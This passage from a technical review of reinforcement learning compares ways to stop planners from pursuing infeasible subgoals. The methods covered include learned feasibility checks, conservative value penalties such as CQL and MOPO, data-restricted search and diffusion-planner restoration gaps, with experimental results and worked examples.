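| PERTASK | Any episode on the same board | E.2, distant E.0 | E.1, nearby E.0 |
| GENERATE | The generator | E.1, some E.2 | E.2 that the generator rarely shows |

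The divisions are less clear in practice. In some experiments PERTASK, which contains no impossible states, also reduced E.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more varied data helped the evaluator generalize.

Their default mixture starts with two thirds EPISODE and one third PERTASK. Each training pair then has a one in four chance of getting a generated target instead, which leaves 50 per cent EPISODE, 25 per cent PERTASK and 25 per cent GENERATE. EPISODE gets the largest share because nearby reachable targets matter most for planning, and using pairs for other targets leaves fewer for learning those distances.

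The generator should learn to propose useful targets, so showing it closed-off states is counterproductive, whereas the evaluator needs to see them. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the generator separately, with FUTURE. When they tried EPISODE or PERTASK, the generator proposed closed-off states significantly more often. No strategy eliminated infeasible proposals, which supports their assumption that some will always remain, at least for this kind of generator.

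GENERATE best answers the objection that the check is just another fallible evaluator, because it trains the evaluator on targets from the same generator that the planner will use. However, impossible targets appear in this training data only as often as the generator proposes them. If 3 per cent of proposals are impossible and a quarter of the training pairs use GENERATE, impossible targets make up fewer than one pair in a hundred. A better generator would propose them even less often, leaving the evaluator with fewer examples of the remaining errors.

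PERTASK depends on the agent returning to the same board. In these experiments, the agent trained on only 50 boards. An episode in SwordShieldMonster lasts at most 128 steps, so 1.5 million interactions gave PERTASK an average of at least 230 episodes per board to draw on. If an agent never saw the same task twice, PERTASK would have no other episodes to use and would be identical to EPISODE.

### The eight experiments

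Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in SwordShieldMonster and in RandDistShift, a simpler grid world with no items to collect. The evaluator was a three-layer network, small by current standards, with the same design throughout.

In the experiments with Skipper and LEAP, the agents trained for 1.5 million interactions on 50 boards with a lava difficulty of 0.4. They were then tested on 20 new boards at each of the difficulties 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. In these tests, the agent started at the edge furthest from the monster, and in SwordShieldMonster it started with empty hands. The evaluator therefore had to recognize infeasible targets on boards it had never seen, though the rules of the game stayed the same.

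| Agent | Environment | Result with the check | Best mixture on new boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | SwordShieldMonster, 12 by 12 | Fewer infeasible targets pursued, better performance | EPISODE and PERTASK |
| LEAP | SwordShieldMonster, 8 by 8 | Fewer infeasible subgoals in plans, better performance | EPISODE and GENERATE |
| Skipper | RandDistShift | Smaller gain from a high starting point | EPISODE and GENERATE |
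| LEAP | RandDistShift | Larger gain than in SwordShieldMonster | Similar to Skipper |
| Dyna | SwordShieldMonster | More accurate values, better performance on training boards | Not compared |
| Dyna | RandDistShift | More accurate values, better performance on training boards | Not compared |
| Random walk, wider targets | SwordShieldMonster | Smaller errors of all three types | Not compared |
| Random walk, wider targets | RandDistShift | Smaller E.0 and E.1 errors | Not compared |

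Each curve averages 20 training runs and has a 95 per cent confidence interval. Zhao and colleagues call the improvements significant but show them in graphs, with no success rates in the text, so the direction of the results is better documented than their size.

The clearest sequence of results comes from Skipper in SwordShieldMonster. With the feasibility check, Skipper estimated distances to impossible and closed-off targets more accurately, chose those targets less often as its next subgoal, and did better on new boards. Closed-off targets caused most of the trouble in this environment, so the mixture with the most PERTASK worked best. In RandDistShift, which has no closed-off states, the mixture with the most GENERATE worked best. The theory predicts this pattern, which is stronger evidence than a general improvement would have been.

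The two random-walk experiments test only the evaluator. Agents given targets widened to include neighbouring states didn't perform well enough to be worth studying, so Zhao and colleagues collected data by random movement instead. The evaluator's errors fell, which shows that the method can learn about sets of states, but not that an agent can plan with them.

### Why LEAP suffers more

Unlike Skipper, LEAP has a useless plan as soon as one subgoal is infeasible. The generator that the two agents share proposed infeasible targets about 8 per cent of the time in SwordShieldMonster. If each subgoal independently has that chance of being infeasible, a random chain of three contains at least one infeasible subgoal with probability

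1 − 0.92³ = 0.22

With six subgoals the probability rises to 39 per cent.

These figures are for random chains, before LEAP selects anything. In a first round of 512 chains, about 400 would contain only feasible subgoals, so LEAP would have plenty of usable plans. But LEAP looks for the shortest chain, and if the evaluator estimates that an impossible state is close to both the agent and the monster, a chain through that state will look shorter than any real route.

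The check removes the shortcut by making the estimated distance *to* the impossible state infinite. The evaluator's estimate of the distance *from* that state may still be meaningless, because no recorded step starts in an impossible state, but this doesn't affect a planner that can't enter the state.

Zhao and colleagues first tried LEAP on 12 by 12 boards in SwordShieldMonster. The longer routes there require more subgoals, and LEAP failed so often that the results were difficult to analyse. They reported results on 8 by 8 boards instead. This was a reasonable way to compare training mixtures, but the published improvement therefore comes from the easier setting. It is still unknown whether the check could make LEAP work on the larger boards, where infeasible subgoals did the most damage.

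### How much of the gain comes from rejection

A better score after adding the evaluator supports the argument only if the score improves because the agent rejects infeasible targets. For Skipper and LEAP, there is good evidence that the evaluator also helps by giving better distance estimates for reachable targets.

In LEAP's SwordShieldMonster experiment, the mixtures with PERTASK led to the fewest closed-off subgoals in plans, but the agent trained with EPISODE and GENERATE performed best. This suggests that rejecting closed-off subgoals was not the main benefit. Zhao and colleagues think the EPISODE and GENERATE mixture performed best because it made LEAP learn distances to reachable subgoals more efficiently, which is plausible. Some of Skipper's gain may also have come from something other than rejection, since PERTASK also improved Skipper's estimates for distant reachable targets.

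In the 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper's own estimator entirely on generated targets. The agent learned to avoid impossible targets but performed badly on new boards because its estimates for ordinary targets were poor. An estimator trained only with PERTASK judged closed-off targets fairly well, but its agent performed worst of all the versions compared because the estimator was inaccurate at short distances. All three versions trained on a mixture of sources did significantly better than these single-source versions.

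An add-on that only vetoed targets might be less vulnerable to this, because the planner could keep using its original estimator for ordinary distances. In Skipper's 2025 version, however, the evaluator both identifies infeasible targets and corrects the agent's estimates. The published comparisons don't separate these two effects. An experiment could do so by letting the new evaluator veto targets while keeping the original distances for those that pass.

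Dyna comes closer to isolating the effect of rejecting infeasible targets. It uses the evaluator only to decide whether to discard a simulated update, not to choose a route, so more accurate distances to reachable targets can't help directly. With the check, Dyna's values were closer to the true optimal ones, and the agent performed better on its training boards. The earlier backward-model experiments had left open whether rejecting bad updates would help, but here the agents did reject updates, using a learned check.

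Another possible explanation is that discarding updates makes the agent learn less from its model, which may help if the model is poor. Zhao and colleagues compare the checked Dyna only with the ordinary one. A third version that discarded the same share of simulated updates at random would show whether it matters *which* updates the agent discards. I expect the choice to matter, because values in the ordinary version were less accurate and the model did produce infeasible states, but the published comparison doesn't establish this.

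### Wrong rejections and what follows them

A check can also do harm by rejecting targets that the agent could have reached. Zhao and colleagues measure E.0 as an error in estimated distance, which does not show how many reachable targets the agent rejected. GENERATE seemed to make Skipper's estimates for reachable targets worse but made LEAP's much better.

The harm from a wrong rejection depends on the planner. Dyna loses one simulated update, and it can tolerate rejecting a whole batch. Skipper loses one candidate among many, and Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of candidates for SwordShieldMonster because it has more states. In LEAP, one wrong rejection can rule out a good chain.

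Early in training, even a correct evaluator will reject many targets that a better policy could reach later. If the agent learned only from targets it had pursued, it might never practise the rejected ones. Hindsight relabeling reduces this risk because the agent also trains on states it reached while pursuing other targets.

After a rejection, a decision-time planner can ask the generator for another target or fall back on more random exploration. Asking again requires few extra proposals when most are feasible. If 8 per cent are infeasible and the check is perfect, the agent needs an average of 1/0.92, or 1.09, proposals for each one it accepts. If 90 per cent were infeasible, it would need ten. Random exploration is riskier because a random step into lava ends an episode in these grid worlds, and a random movement by a physical robot could break something.

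The check adds one pass through a small network for each target. During training, GENERATE also runs the generator for a quarter of the pairs. This adds little compute with the small generators used here, but could add a lot with a large image or video model.

### Beyond grid worlds

The learning rule assigns its zeros by testing whether the agent has reached the target. This test is easy in a grid world, where two states either match or don't. With continuous positions or camera images, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so someone has to decide how similar two states must be to count as a match. If the test is too strict, reachable targets will look infeasible, and if it is too loose, the evaluator will count near misses as arrivals.

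Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when they added the evaluator to DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer. They compared the model's internal representations of two states, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. They also required the agent's predictions of value, reward and discount to be similar for both states. The arrival test therefore depends on other learned parts of the agent, including the value function that the check is supposed to protect.

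The evaluator then rejected an imagined state if it seemed unlikely to follow from the one before or unreachable from the real state where the sequence began. A rejected state's value was no longer used to train earlier states. The agent could still learn from the later part of the sequence, because a state that can't follow from one situation may be reachable from another.

In preliminary tests on Atari games, with 100,000 interactions, the gains over the ordinary agent were negligible. The evaluator had learned something sensible, since its distances roughly agreed with the time between states in the recorded and imagined sequences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DreamerV2's representations take much of the training period to settle, which leaves the evaluator little time to adapt. They lacked the computing power for longer runs. Their explanation may be right, but the result is equally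 consistent with infeasible states doing little harm in these games, or with the evaluator missing the harmful ones.

Zhao names the reliance on grid worlds as the main limitation of this work and does not claim that the method is a complete solution. The new boards in the tests also followed the same rules as the training boards. An evaluator that has learned that agents can't put down a sword would keep rejecting targets that become reachable in a game where they can. The method also doesn't apply to planners that propose targets as signals to maximize and never test whether the agent has arrived, because the learning rule counts from zero at arrival.

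## The case for conservative scores and search close to the data

A planner does not need a separate veto on infeasible targets if its scores are low wherever it has little evidence, or if its search stays out of those regions. Both remedies address the optimizer's curse without requiring anyone to know which targets are impossible. The first lowers the inflated scores, and the second keeps the planner from considering them.

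Most of these methods grew out of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent cannot correct an overestimated value by trying the action, so training has to lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions in advance.

### Penalties where evidence is thin

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to ordinary Q-learning. Training still moves the value of each recorded action towards the usual target, T, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It also lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises the values of actions that appear in the records. If the values are in a table, one round of training gives

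Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α · (μ(a) / β(a) − 1)

Here β(a) is how often the recorded policy took action a in state s, μ(a) is how often the new policy would take it, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the recorded policy took action A in 90 per cent of its visits to a state and action B in 10 per cent. T is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the new policy would choose B 80 per cent of the time. With α at 0.05, B loses 0.05 × (80/10 − 1), or 0.35, and falls to 0.25. A gains about 0.04 and rises to 0.44, so the agent now prefers A. In the usual version of the method, μ favours the actions with the highest current values, so the penalty is largest for the actions that a search for high scores would find.

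Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the estimated average value of the new policy's actions will not exceed the true average. The proof assumes that the recorded policy takes each action at least occasionally. If it never took an action, nothing in the table would counteract the penalty, and that action's estimated value would fall without limit. A neural network generalizes from similar recorded actions, which can keep the estimate from falling so far.

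Conservative Q-learning outperformed earlier methods in simulated mazes where a four-legged robot had to combine parts of recorded journeys into a route that no single journey had followed. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, it scored 61 and 54 in two medium-sized mazes, compared with 0 and 8 for the best earlier method. It scored about 15 in the large mazes, where all the others scored 0. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted with actual returns on three tasks. Their method's predictions were too low, as intended, while other methods tended to overestimate.

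In a two-level agent, choosing a subgoal is an action of the upper level, so the same penalty could lower the scores of subgoals that the agent never reached from its present state. These would include the closed-off state in the sword-and-shield example, because no recorded agent reached it after picking up the sword. But Kumar and colleagues apply the penalty only in recorded states. Ordinary Q-learning evaluates only those states, but a planner with a world model also evaluates others, and the penalty would not lower the value of a state such as a board with no agent on it.

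Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, penalize unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. Their agent trains on transitions predicted by a world model, as Dyna does, but replaces the reward r for each predicted step with

r − λu

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about that step, and λ sets the price of uncertainty. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its true return. The agent can then maximize the penalized return without fooling itself.

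A second result shows that the learned policy's return falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty that the other policy would encounter. The agent can therefore expect to come close to a good policy that stays where the model is accurate, but the guarantee is weak for one that goes where the model is uncertain.

The theoretical value of λ can be severe. If no step earns more than 1 and γ is 0.95, the most general version of the argument sets λ at 19, so an uncertainty of 0.05 cancels almost all of even the largest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ for each task. They also have no u that is certain to be at least as large as the true error. As a rule of thumb, they train several networks that each predict the next state and how much it might vary, and use the largest predicted variation as u.

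The two groups disagree about whether to estimate uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates had generally worked badly in offline learning, which needs them to be very accurate. Their own penalty doesn't use them. Yu and colleagues accept this criticism for value functions but argue that it's different for world models, which learn by ordinary prediction from every recorded transition. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of Yu and colleagues' approach to real robots.

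### How large a penalty

The value of λ can determine which target a planner pursues. In the sword-and-shield example, the feasible walk to the shield scored 0.25 and the closed-off state beside the sword scored 0.77. Suppose the planner subtracts λu from each score, and that u is 0.05 for the walk, which resembles many recorded episodes, and 0.60 for the closed-off state. The planner then chooses the closed-off state if λ is below about 0.95 and the walk if λ is higher.

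A third target is a gap in the lava that leads to the shield by a much shorter route. The agent could win in 11 steps that way, so the target is worth 0.95^11, or 0.57. No recorded agent has crossed such a gap, and its uncertainty u is 0.45. All the uncertainties are invented.

| Target | u | Score with λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known walk to the shield | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
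| Closed-off state | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| New route through the gap | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

No value of λ makes the planner choose the gap, although it is the best target. A penalty large enough to rule out the closed-off state also rules out the gap. If u for the gap were 0.20, the planner would choose the gap for any λ between 0.5 and about 2.1. Tuning λ therefore helps only if u is clearly higher for targets the agent cannot reach than for reachable ones it has never tried.

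A recent robotics method shows how much the strength of a penalty matters in practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a robot policy on video that a world model generates. Training of this kind can reward a policy for successes that happen only in the faulty video. Their remedy gives each short segment of video a hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1 and replaces its reward R with

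(1 − αH) · R

They use an α of 0.3 for most of their experiments. If an imagined success earns 1 and an imagined failure earns 0, a success in a segment with the worst possible hallucination score still earns 0.7. The policy will learn to prefer a believable success over a hallucinated one, but also a hallucinated success over a believable failure. Only an α near 1 would remove the second preference.

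On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the effect of the penalty varied by task type. After 200 training steps with α at 0.3, it raised the success rate from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on tasks that test spatial relations and from 49.6 to 52.2 per cent on tasks that vary the object. On tasks that vary the goal, it lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to more severe hallucination in those tasks, and with α at 1 the success rate rose to 66.2 per cent. Their explanation is consistent with these results, but it also means that the penalty's strength has to be tuned for each kind of task.

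They also tested each method on a real G1 robot, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. Their method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, the policy before this training in 27, and training in the same kind of world model without the penalty in 29. The difference of three attempts between training with and without the penalty could easily be chance.

The hallucination score comes from a separate network, trained by comparing generated video with what the camera recorded. In that respect the method is close to the add-on evaluator of Zhao and colleagues, but it lowers a reward gradually, whereas their version of Dyna discards the update.

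### Scores that fall after a failure

If the agent can act in its environment, it can also lower a subgoal's score after trying the subgoal and failing. Hindsight relabeling can prevent this. If the upper level of an agent proposes a subgoal behind a wall and the lower level gets stuck on the way, the relabeled record shows a success, so the upper level gets no evidence against its original proposal.

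In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) change what the upper level records. If the agent reaches its subgoal, the upper level records the full reward collected on the way, and the episode continues. If the agent fails, the upper level records a return of zero and the episode ends, so the agent also loses any reward it might have earned later. A third kind of record credits the last waypoint the agent reached before failing, which shows how far along the route it could reliably get. A return of zero discourages a choice only if successful choices earn more than zero, as they do when the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal.

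The agent also plans its routes around places where it has often failed. It multiplies the estimated distance to a waypoint by five times the failure rate there, if that factor is above 1. A failure rate of 40 per cent doubles the distance, and a rate below 20 per cent leaves it unchanged. The agent still goes through a difficult bottleneck if that is the only route.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks with a four-legged robot or a robot arm, and it matched or beat the other methods on all of them. In the hardest maze, the robot had to collect two keys before reaching the goal. When they restored hindsight relabeling at the upper level, or replaced the three kinds of record with an ordinary memory, the agent failed to learn the task at all. Simple exploration bonuses or a better route planner cannot explain these failures, because the altered versions kept both.

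This score is low because the agent has evidence of failure, which is a firmer basis than a lack of evidence. But the agent has to fail to get that evidence, which is practical for a simulated robot that can get stuck thousands of times and impossible for an offline agent, which cannot try at all. The method also assumes that the designer knows the space of possible goals. Here that space consists mostly of positions, so the generator is unlikely to produce an impossible situation.

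### Keeping the search near recorded behaviour

The second remedy leaves the scores alone and restricts what the planner may compare. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, explain why this can be necessary even during training. They assume that each action has a certain outcome, so the value of a goal is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach it. A route through some subgoal w cannot be shorter than the shortest route, which means that

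V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route. An agent can therefore learn V(s, g) by trying every possible subgoal w and keeping the largest product. This works in a small table, but with a neural network, one overestimate is enough to spoil it. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, so its true value is 0.36. If the network mistakenly gives 0.9 to both stretches of a route through some impossible state, their product is 0.81, which the agent keeps because it is the largest. The agent then stores 0.81 as the value of the whole route and may reuse that value when it evaluates a longer route.

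Park and colleagues restrict subgoals to those that lie between the start and the goal in the same recorded trajectory, so the agent has certainly travelled from the start to the subgoal and from there to the goal. They also replace the maximum with a softer rule, expectile regression, which penalizes estimates below the target more than estimates above it. If nine subgoals give 0.36 and one gives 0.81, the maximum is 0.81. Expectile regression gives 0.45 with a weight of 0.7 on estimates below the target and 0.3 on estimates above it.

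The method solved 97 per cent of attempts at a long button puzzle with a simulated robot arm, compared with 47 per cent for the best alternative in the main comparison. On a larger puzzle it solved 51 per cent, compared with 37 per cent, and in a giant maze it tied with the best alternative at 79 per cent. Two earlier methods based on the same inequality, but without these limits, solved 2 per cent or less on all three tasks. When Park and colleagues allowed random states as subgoals, success fell substantially. They note that a random state is seldom on a useful route, so learning from random subgoals requires a more aggressive maximum and becomes unstable. The drop supports restricting the subgoals, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from infeasible states.

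Restricting an evaluator's training data does not lower its scores for anything outside that data. Park and colleagues' value function, like FUTURE, learns only from pairs in which the agent reached the second state from the first. A planner that searched freely among all states could still find one that the value function overrates.

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a planner searches freely with a model that learned only from recorded behaviour. They started with LeWorldModel, a compact latent world model that turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers. Its planner uses CEM to find a sequence of actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to the goal image's list. They call this planner *flat* because it works only with individual actions.

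They then added an upper level, Hi-LeWM, and left the original model unchanged. One new network compresses up to 15 consecutive actions into a *macro-action* of 32 numbers, and another predicts the state that follows a macro-action. At the upper level, CEM searches for the macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal. The first predicted state then becomes a subgoal for the flat planner. The score depends only on the last state in the plan, so nothing directly rewards a realistic first subgoal.

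The main test was PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Each goal came from a recorded demonstration, 25, 50 or 75 steps (the *offset*) after the starting point. Every final goal was reachable because the demonstrator had reached it. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. Each figure is the best of several planner settings, averaged over three runs of 50 episodes.

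| Planner | Offset 25 | Offset 50 | Offset 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Two levels, search near the data | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| Two levels, near the data, staged | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

With free search, the upper level made the agent worse at every offset, including the long ones where subgoals should help most. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues gave the flat planner *oracle* subgoals, which were true later states from the demonstration, and success at offset 50 rose to 73.3 per cent. The lower level could therefore follow good subgoals, and the main problem was the subgoals it was getting. When the researchers turned the chosen subgoals back into pictures, these were blurred and did not match positions the agent could reach.

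They also measured how far the upper level's predictions were from the recorded states, using mean squared error.

| Macro-actions used for the prediction | First subgoal | Second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ones, starting again from the true state | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recorded ones, continuing from the first prediction | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Ones chosen by CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With recorded macro-actions, the error grows from the first subgoal to the second, as expected. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, the first error is four times as large as with recorded ones, and the second is about a twentieth as large. The second error is low because CEM chose those macro-actions to bring the final prediction close to the goal, not because the model predicts better. It found sequences that the model predicts will end near the goal after passing through a strange intermediate state.

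The first error does not prove that the intermediate state was infeasible, since a good alternative route would also differ from the demonstration. The oracle subgoals are similarly inconclusive, because they are useful as well as reachable. The blurred pictures are the most direct sign of infeasible targets, but Caselli and colleagues show only examples and give no count.

Their remedy is to start CEM's search from behaviour recorded in the training data. They encode macro-action sequences from that data and store them in a bank. Each candidate plan is a stored sequence plus a small random change, and CEM adjusts only that change, so the search can go only a little beyond what an agent did. This limit is more informative than clipping each action to a permitted range because it also covers how actions fit together.

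The bank raised success at offset 50 from 38.7 to 48.7 per cent, still below the flat planner. Staged execution raised it further, to 64.0 per cent. Normally the upper level replans every few steps and uses only the first subgoal of each plan. In staged execution, it plans once, and the lower level then pursues each subgoal in turn for a fixed time. Caselli and colleagues suggest that constant replanning can disrupt a good sequence of subgoals.

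The full results show that the effect of each change depends on the other. With plans of two subgoals at offset 50, searching near the data made almost no difference under constant replanning (35.3 per cent success before and 34.7 after). Staging alone raised success with the free search from 35.3 to 42.0 per cent, and both changes together raised it to 64.0. At offset 75, searching near the data more than doubled success under replanning, from 15.3 to 32.7 per cent, but success with staging reached only 22.0. A longer plan is more likely to contain a mistake, and a staged agent cannot correct it. Searching near the data removed some bad subgoals, but the agent still needed to execute the plan in a way that suited the plan's length.

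The comparison between free and restricted search is fairer than comparing either with the flat planner, because the two searches used the same model and sampled the same number of candidates. Reporting the best of several settings inflates every result in the table, and the two-level planners had more settings to choose from. Caselli and colleagues also mention that a similar two-level planner with a larger world model did much better on PushT, so free search need not fail this badly elsewhere.

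### Reachable targets that the data lack

The main objection to this approach is that a target can be unlike the data and still be reachable. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss new targets it could reach, and finding new solutions is often the reason for planning.

Yu and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested it. They took recordings of a simulated two-legged runner called halfcheetah and changed the task to reward jumping while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rule. MOPO scored 4,017, the same method without the penalty scored 2,971, and the best method that stayed close to the recorded actions scored 1,070. In a second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, only slightly more than the best recorded episode (2,312) and the best method that stayed close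 to the recorded actions (2,333). Without the penalty, MOPO scored 14.

So a penalty can still allow new behaviour, and in these two tasks it made new behaviour more reliable. Yu and colleagues credit the penalty's gradual form, which lets the agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead somewhere valuable and then return to familiar states. MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends an imagined episode as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold.

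Other results show that caution can hurt performance. MOPO scored 24 on recordings of a one-legged hopper that included expert performances, compared with 56 without its penalty and 112 for imitation of the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also criticises MOPO for often failing to recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning performs worse as random behaviour makes up more of the recordings, perhaps because its penalty keeps the agent close to bad actions as well as good ones. Less expert data would hurt most methods, though, so the drop alone doesn't show that conservative Q-learning is too cautious.

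Caselli and colleagues' second environment, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube, gives a cleaner comparison. The flat planner's success didn't collapse as goals got further away, and restricting the search to plans near the data often lowered success. With plans of two subgoals under constant replanning, the restriction lowered success from 69.3 to 54.7 per cent at offset 25 and from 58.7 to 42.7 per cent at offset 75. With three subgoals at offset 50, it lowered success from 47.3 to 29.3 per cent. The best setting with the restriction was still slightly better than the best without it at the two longer offsets, because the restriction didn't lower success for plans of a single subgoal. The model and the search budget were the same in each pair, so the restriction itself must have ruled out useful plans or made them harder to find.

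On PushT, the researchers also tried replacing the continuous macro-actions with a fixed list, so that the search could propose only actions on the list. A list of 128 raised success at offset 75 from 20 to 34 per cent. A list of 16 gave no improvement there and lowered success at offset 50 from 46 to 38 per cent, apparently because a list that short leaves out behaviour the agent needs.

An agent that can explore can gather the evidence that a conservative score lacks. Hwang and colleagues concede that their zero returns make the upper level avoid regions where it has failed, including regions it might later learn to reach. They add a second policy for choosing subgoals during training. One third of its choices are the final goal, one third are the subgoal with the highest current score, and one third come from the least explored part of the map. Removing this policy made the agent worse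 in the two-key maze. However, exploring leads to more failures, and an agent that must work from a fixed dataset cannot do it.

### Confident errors

A penalty based on uncertainty also assumes that the agent's estimated uncertainty is high where its world model is wrong. Nobody can check this directly, because the model's true error depends on the real dynamics, which are what it is being trained to predict. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this error cannot be calculated, so the penalty has to rely on an estimated upper bound. MOPO's guarantee holds only if that bound is correct. Yu and colleagues recommend a larger λ if u is too low, but this does not help when u is close to zero for an impossible step.

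Researchers disagree on what u should measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes methods of this kind as measuring how much several models' predictions differ, which indicates what the models have not learned. But MOPO's u is the largest variation that any one of the models predicts, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes it as an estimate of randomness in the world. The two measures can give different results because the models' predictions for a step may differ sharply even when each model predicts very little variation.

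Chen and colleagues tested their hallucination score against human judgment on 50 segments of generated video, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one sound segment, the network scored the hallucinated one higher 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality picked out the hallucinated one only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so hallucinated segments tended to look better than sound ones. Yet image quality makes up a quarter of the network's training target. Fifty segments from one simulator is a small test, but it shows that a reliability score can work on the kind of data it was trained for, and that a plausible substitute can be misleading.

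The closed-off state in the sword-and-shield example is a harder case. The calculation above used an uncertainty of 0.60 for it, but with real networks the value might be much lower. The board looks normal, and agents that fetched the shield first have often stood on that square. Several networks trained on the same records could all learn the same false distance of one step, and their agreement would make the estimated uncertainty low. With u at 0.05 and λ at 1, the state's score would fall only from 0.77 to 0.72, and the planner would still choose it. Searching near recorded states would not exclude it either, unless the search also checked that some agent had reached it after picking up the sword. Zhao and colleagues' learning rule raises the false distance each time the pair appears in training, whether or not the networks agree.

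## The case for testing whether a generated plan can be executed

A conservative score still uses one number both to find valuable plans and to rule out impossible ones. In *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these jobs conflict when an agent learns from recorded data, because looking for value encourages an evaluator to extrapolate beyond the data, while judging feasibility requires it to stay close to them. They therefore measure value and feasibility separately, and measure feasibility on the proposed plan itself.

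A plan contains more information to check than a target does. In the sword-and-shield example, the closed-off state looked one step away because it was on a neighbouring square. But a plan that listed every state on the way there would have to include a step in which the sword leaves the agent's hand, and there is no such step in the recorded data. A model that has learned only which single steps are possible could find this fault without estimating distances.

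### How a diffusion planner makes a plan

Researchers built most of these checks for diffusion planners, which turn random noise into a trajectory, a list of states that may also include the actions between them. Training adds noise to every number in a recorded trajectory and teaches a neural network to predict that noise. To make a plan, the agent starts with pure noise and its current state, and the network removes some of the noise in each of perhaps 20 rounds. The network generates the whole trajectory at once instead of computing each state from the one before. The agent can usually get from each state to the next, because this was possible in the training data, but the method does not guarantee it.

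Planners commonly get a valuable plan from such a model in one of two ways. Diffuser (2022), which much of this work builds on, uses a learned estimate of future reward to push the plan towards higher rewards in each round. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes a trade-off in which too strong a push makes the plan less realistic. DV (2025) instead generates many plans without this push and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The agent carries out the first action of that plan and then plans again.

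Suppose a wall stands between an agent and its goal, and a planner generates 50 plans. Of these, 45 go around the wall in 30 steps and 5 go straight through it in 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the long plans are worth 0.21 and the short ones 0.60, so the planner picks a short one. As with the closed-off state beside the sword, the value is correct, but the mistake is to treat the plan as feasible.

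If the agent is next to the wall, the first step is impossible. DV's plans contain only states, so it needs an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that estimates which action leads from one state to the next. The network returns an action even when no action connects the two states. The agent bumps into the wall, plans again from the same place, and may pick the same kind of plan.

A diffusion model can avoid proposing infeasible states by generating actions instead of states. As *DDAT* (2025) points out, the states that result from a sequence of actions are feasible by definition. But the planner then has to predict where the actions lead, and that prediction can be wrong.

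### The restoration gap

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, developed an early check that uses the diffusion model to test its own plans. It adds a large amount of noise to a finished plan τ, has the model remove the noise, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. The average distance over many random draws of noise is the *restoration gap*:

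gap(τ) = E ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖

Here ε is random noise, σ sets its size, and E stands for the average.

The model learned from many trajectories that follow corridors, so it should return such a plan nearly unchanged. It is more likely to return a different plan when the original crosses a wall. In a large simulated maze, the gap between the original and returned plans was larger for plans that crossed walls, so a planner could reject any plan whose gap exceeds a threshold.

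Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances rare. However, the proof assumes that the diffusion model makes sufficiently larger corrections to infeasible plans than to feasible ones. The check depends mostly on this assumption, which nobody can confirm in advance for a new task.

To use the gap while a plan is still taking shape, Lee and colleagues train another network, the gap predictor G. It sees partly denoised plans and learns to predict their restoration gaps by minimizing the squared error. The diffusion model supplies both the plans and the gaps, so no one has to label any plan as infeasible. In each round of denoising, the planner then pushes the plan in the direction

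∇J − β∇G

where J is the estimated total reward, β is the weight on the gap, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The push favours plans with higher rewards and smaller gaps.

But G is a learned evaluator too, and the planner can find plans whose gap it underestimates. When Lee and colleagues gave the planner a larger budget, it produced such adversarial plans and performance fell. They added a penalty for plans in which a few steps account for most of the predicted gap, because they take this concentration as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Every penalty strength they tried improved the planner's performance.

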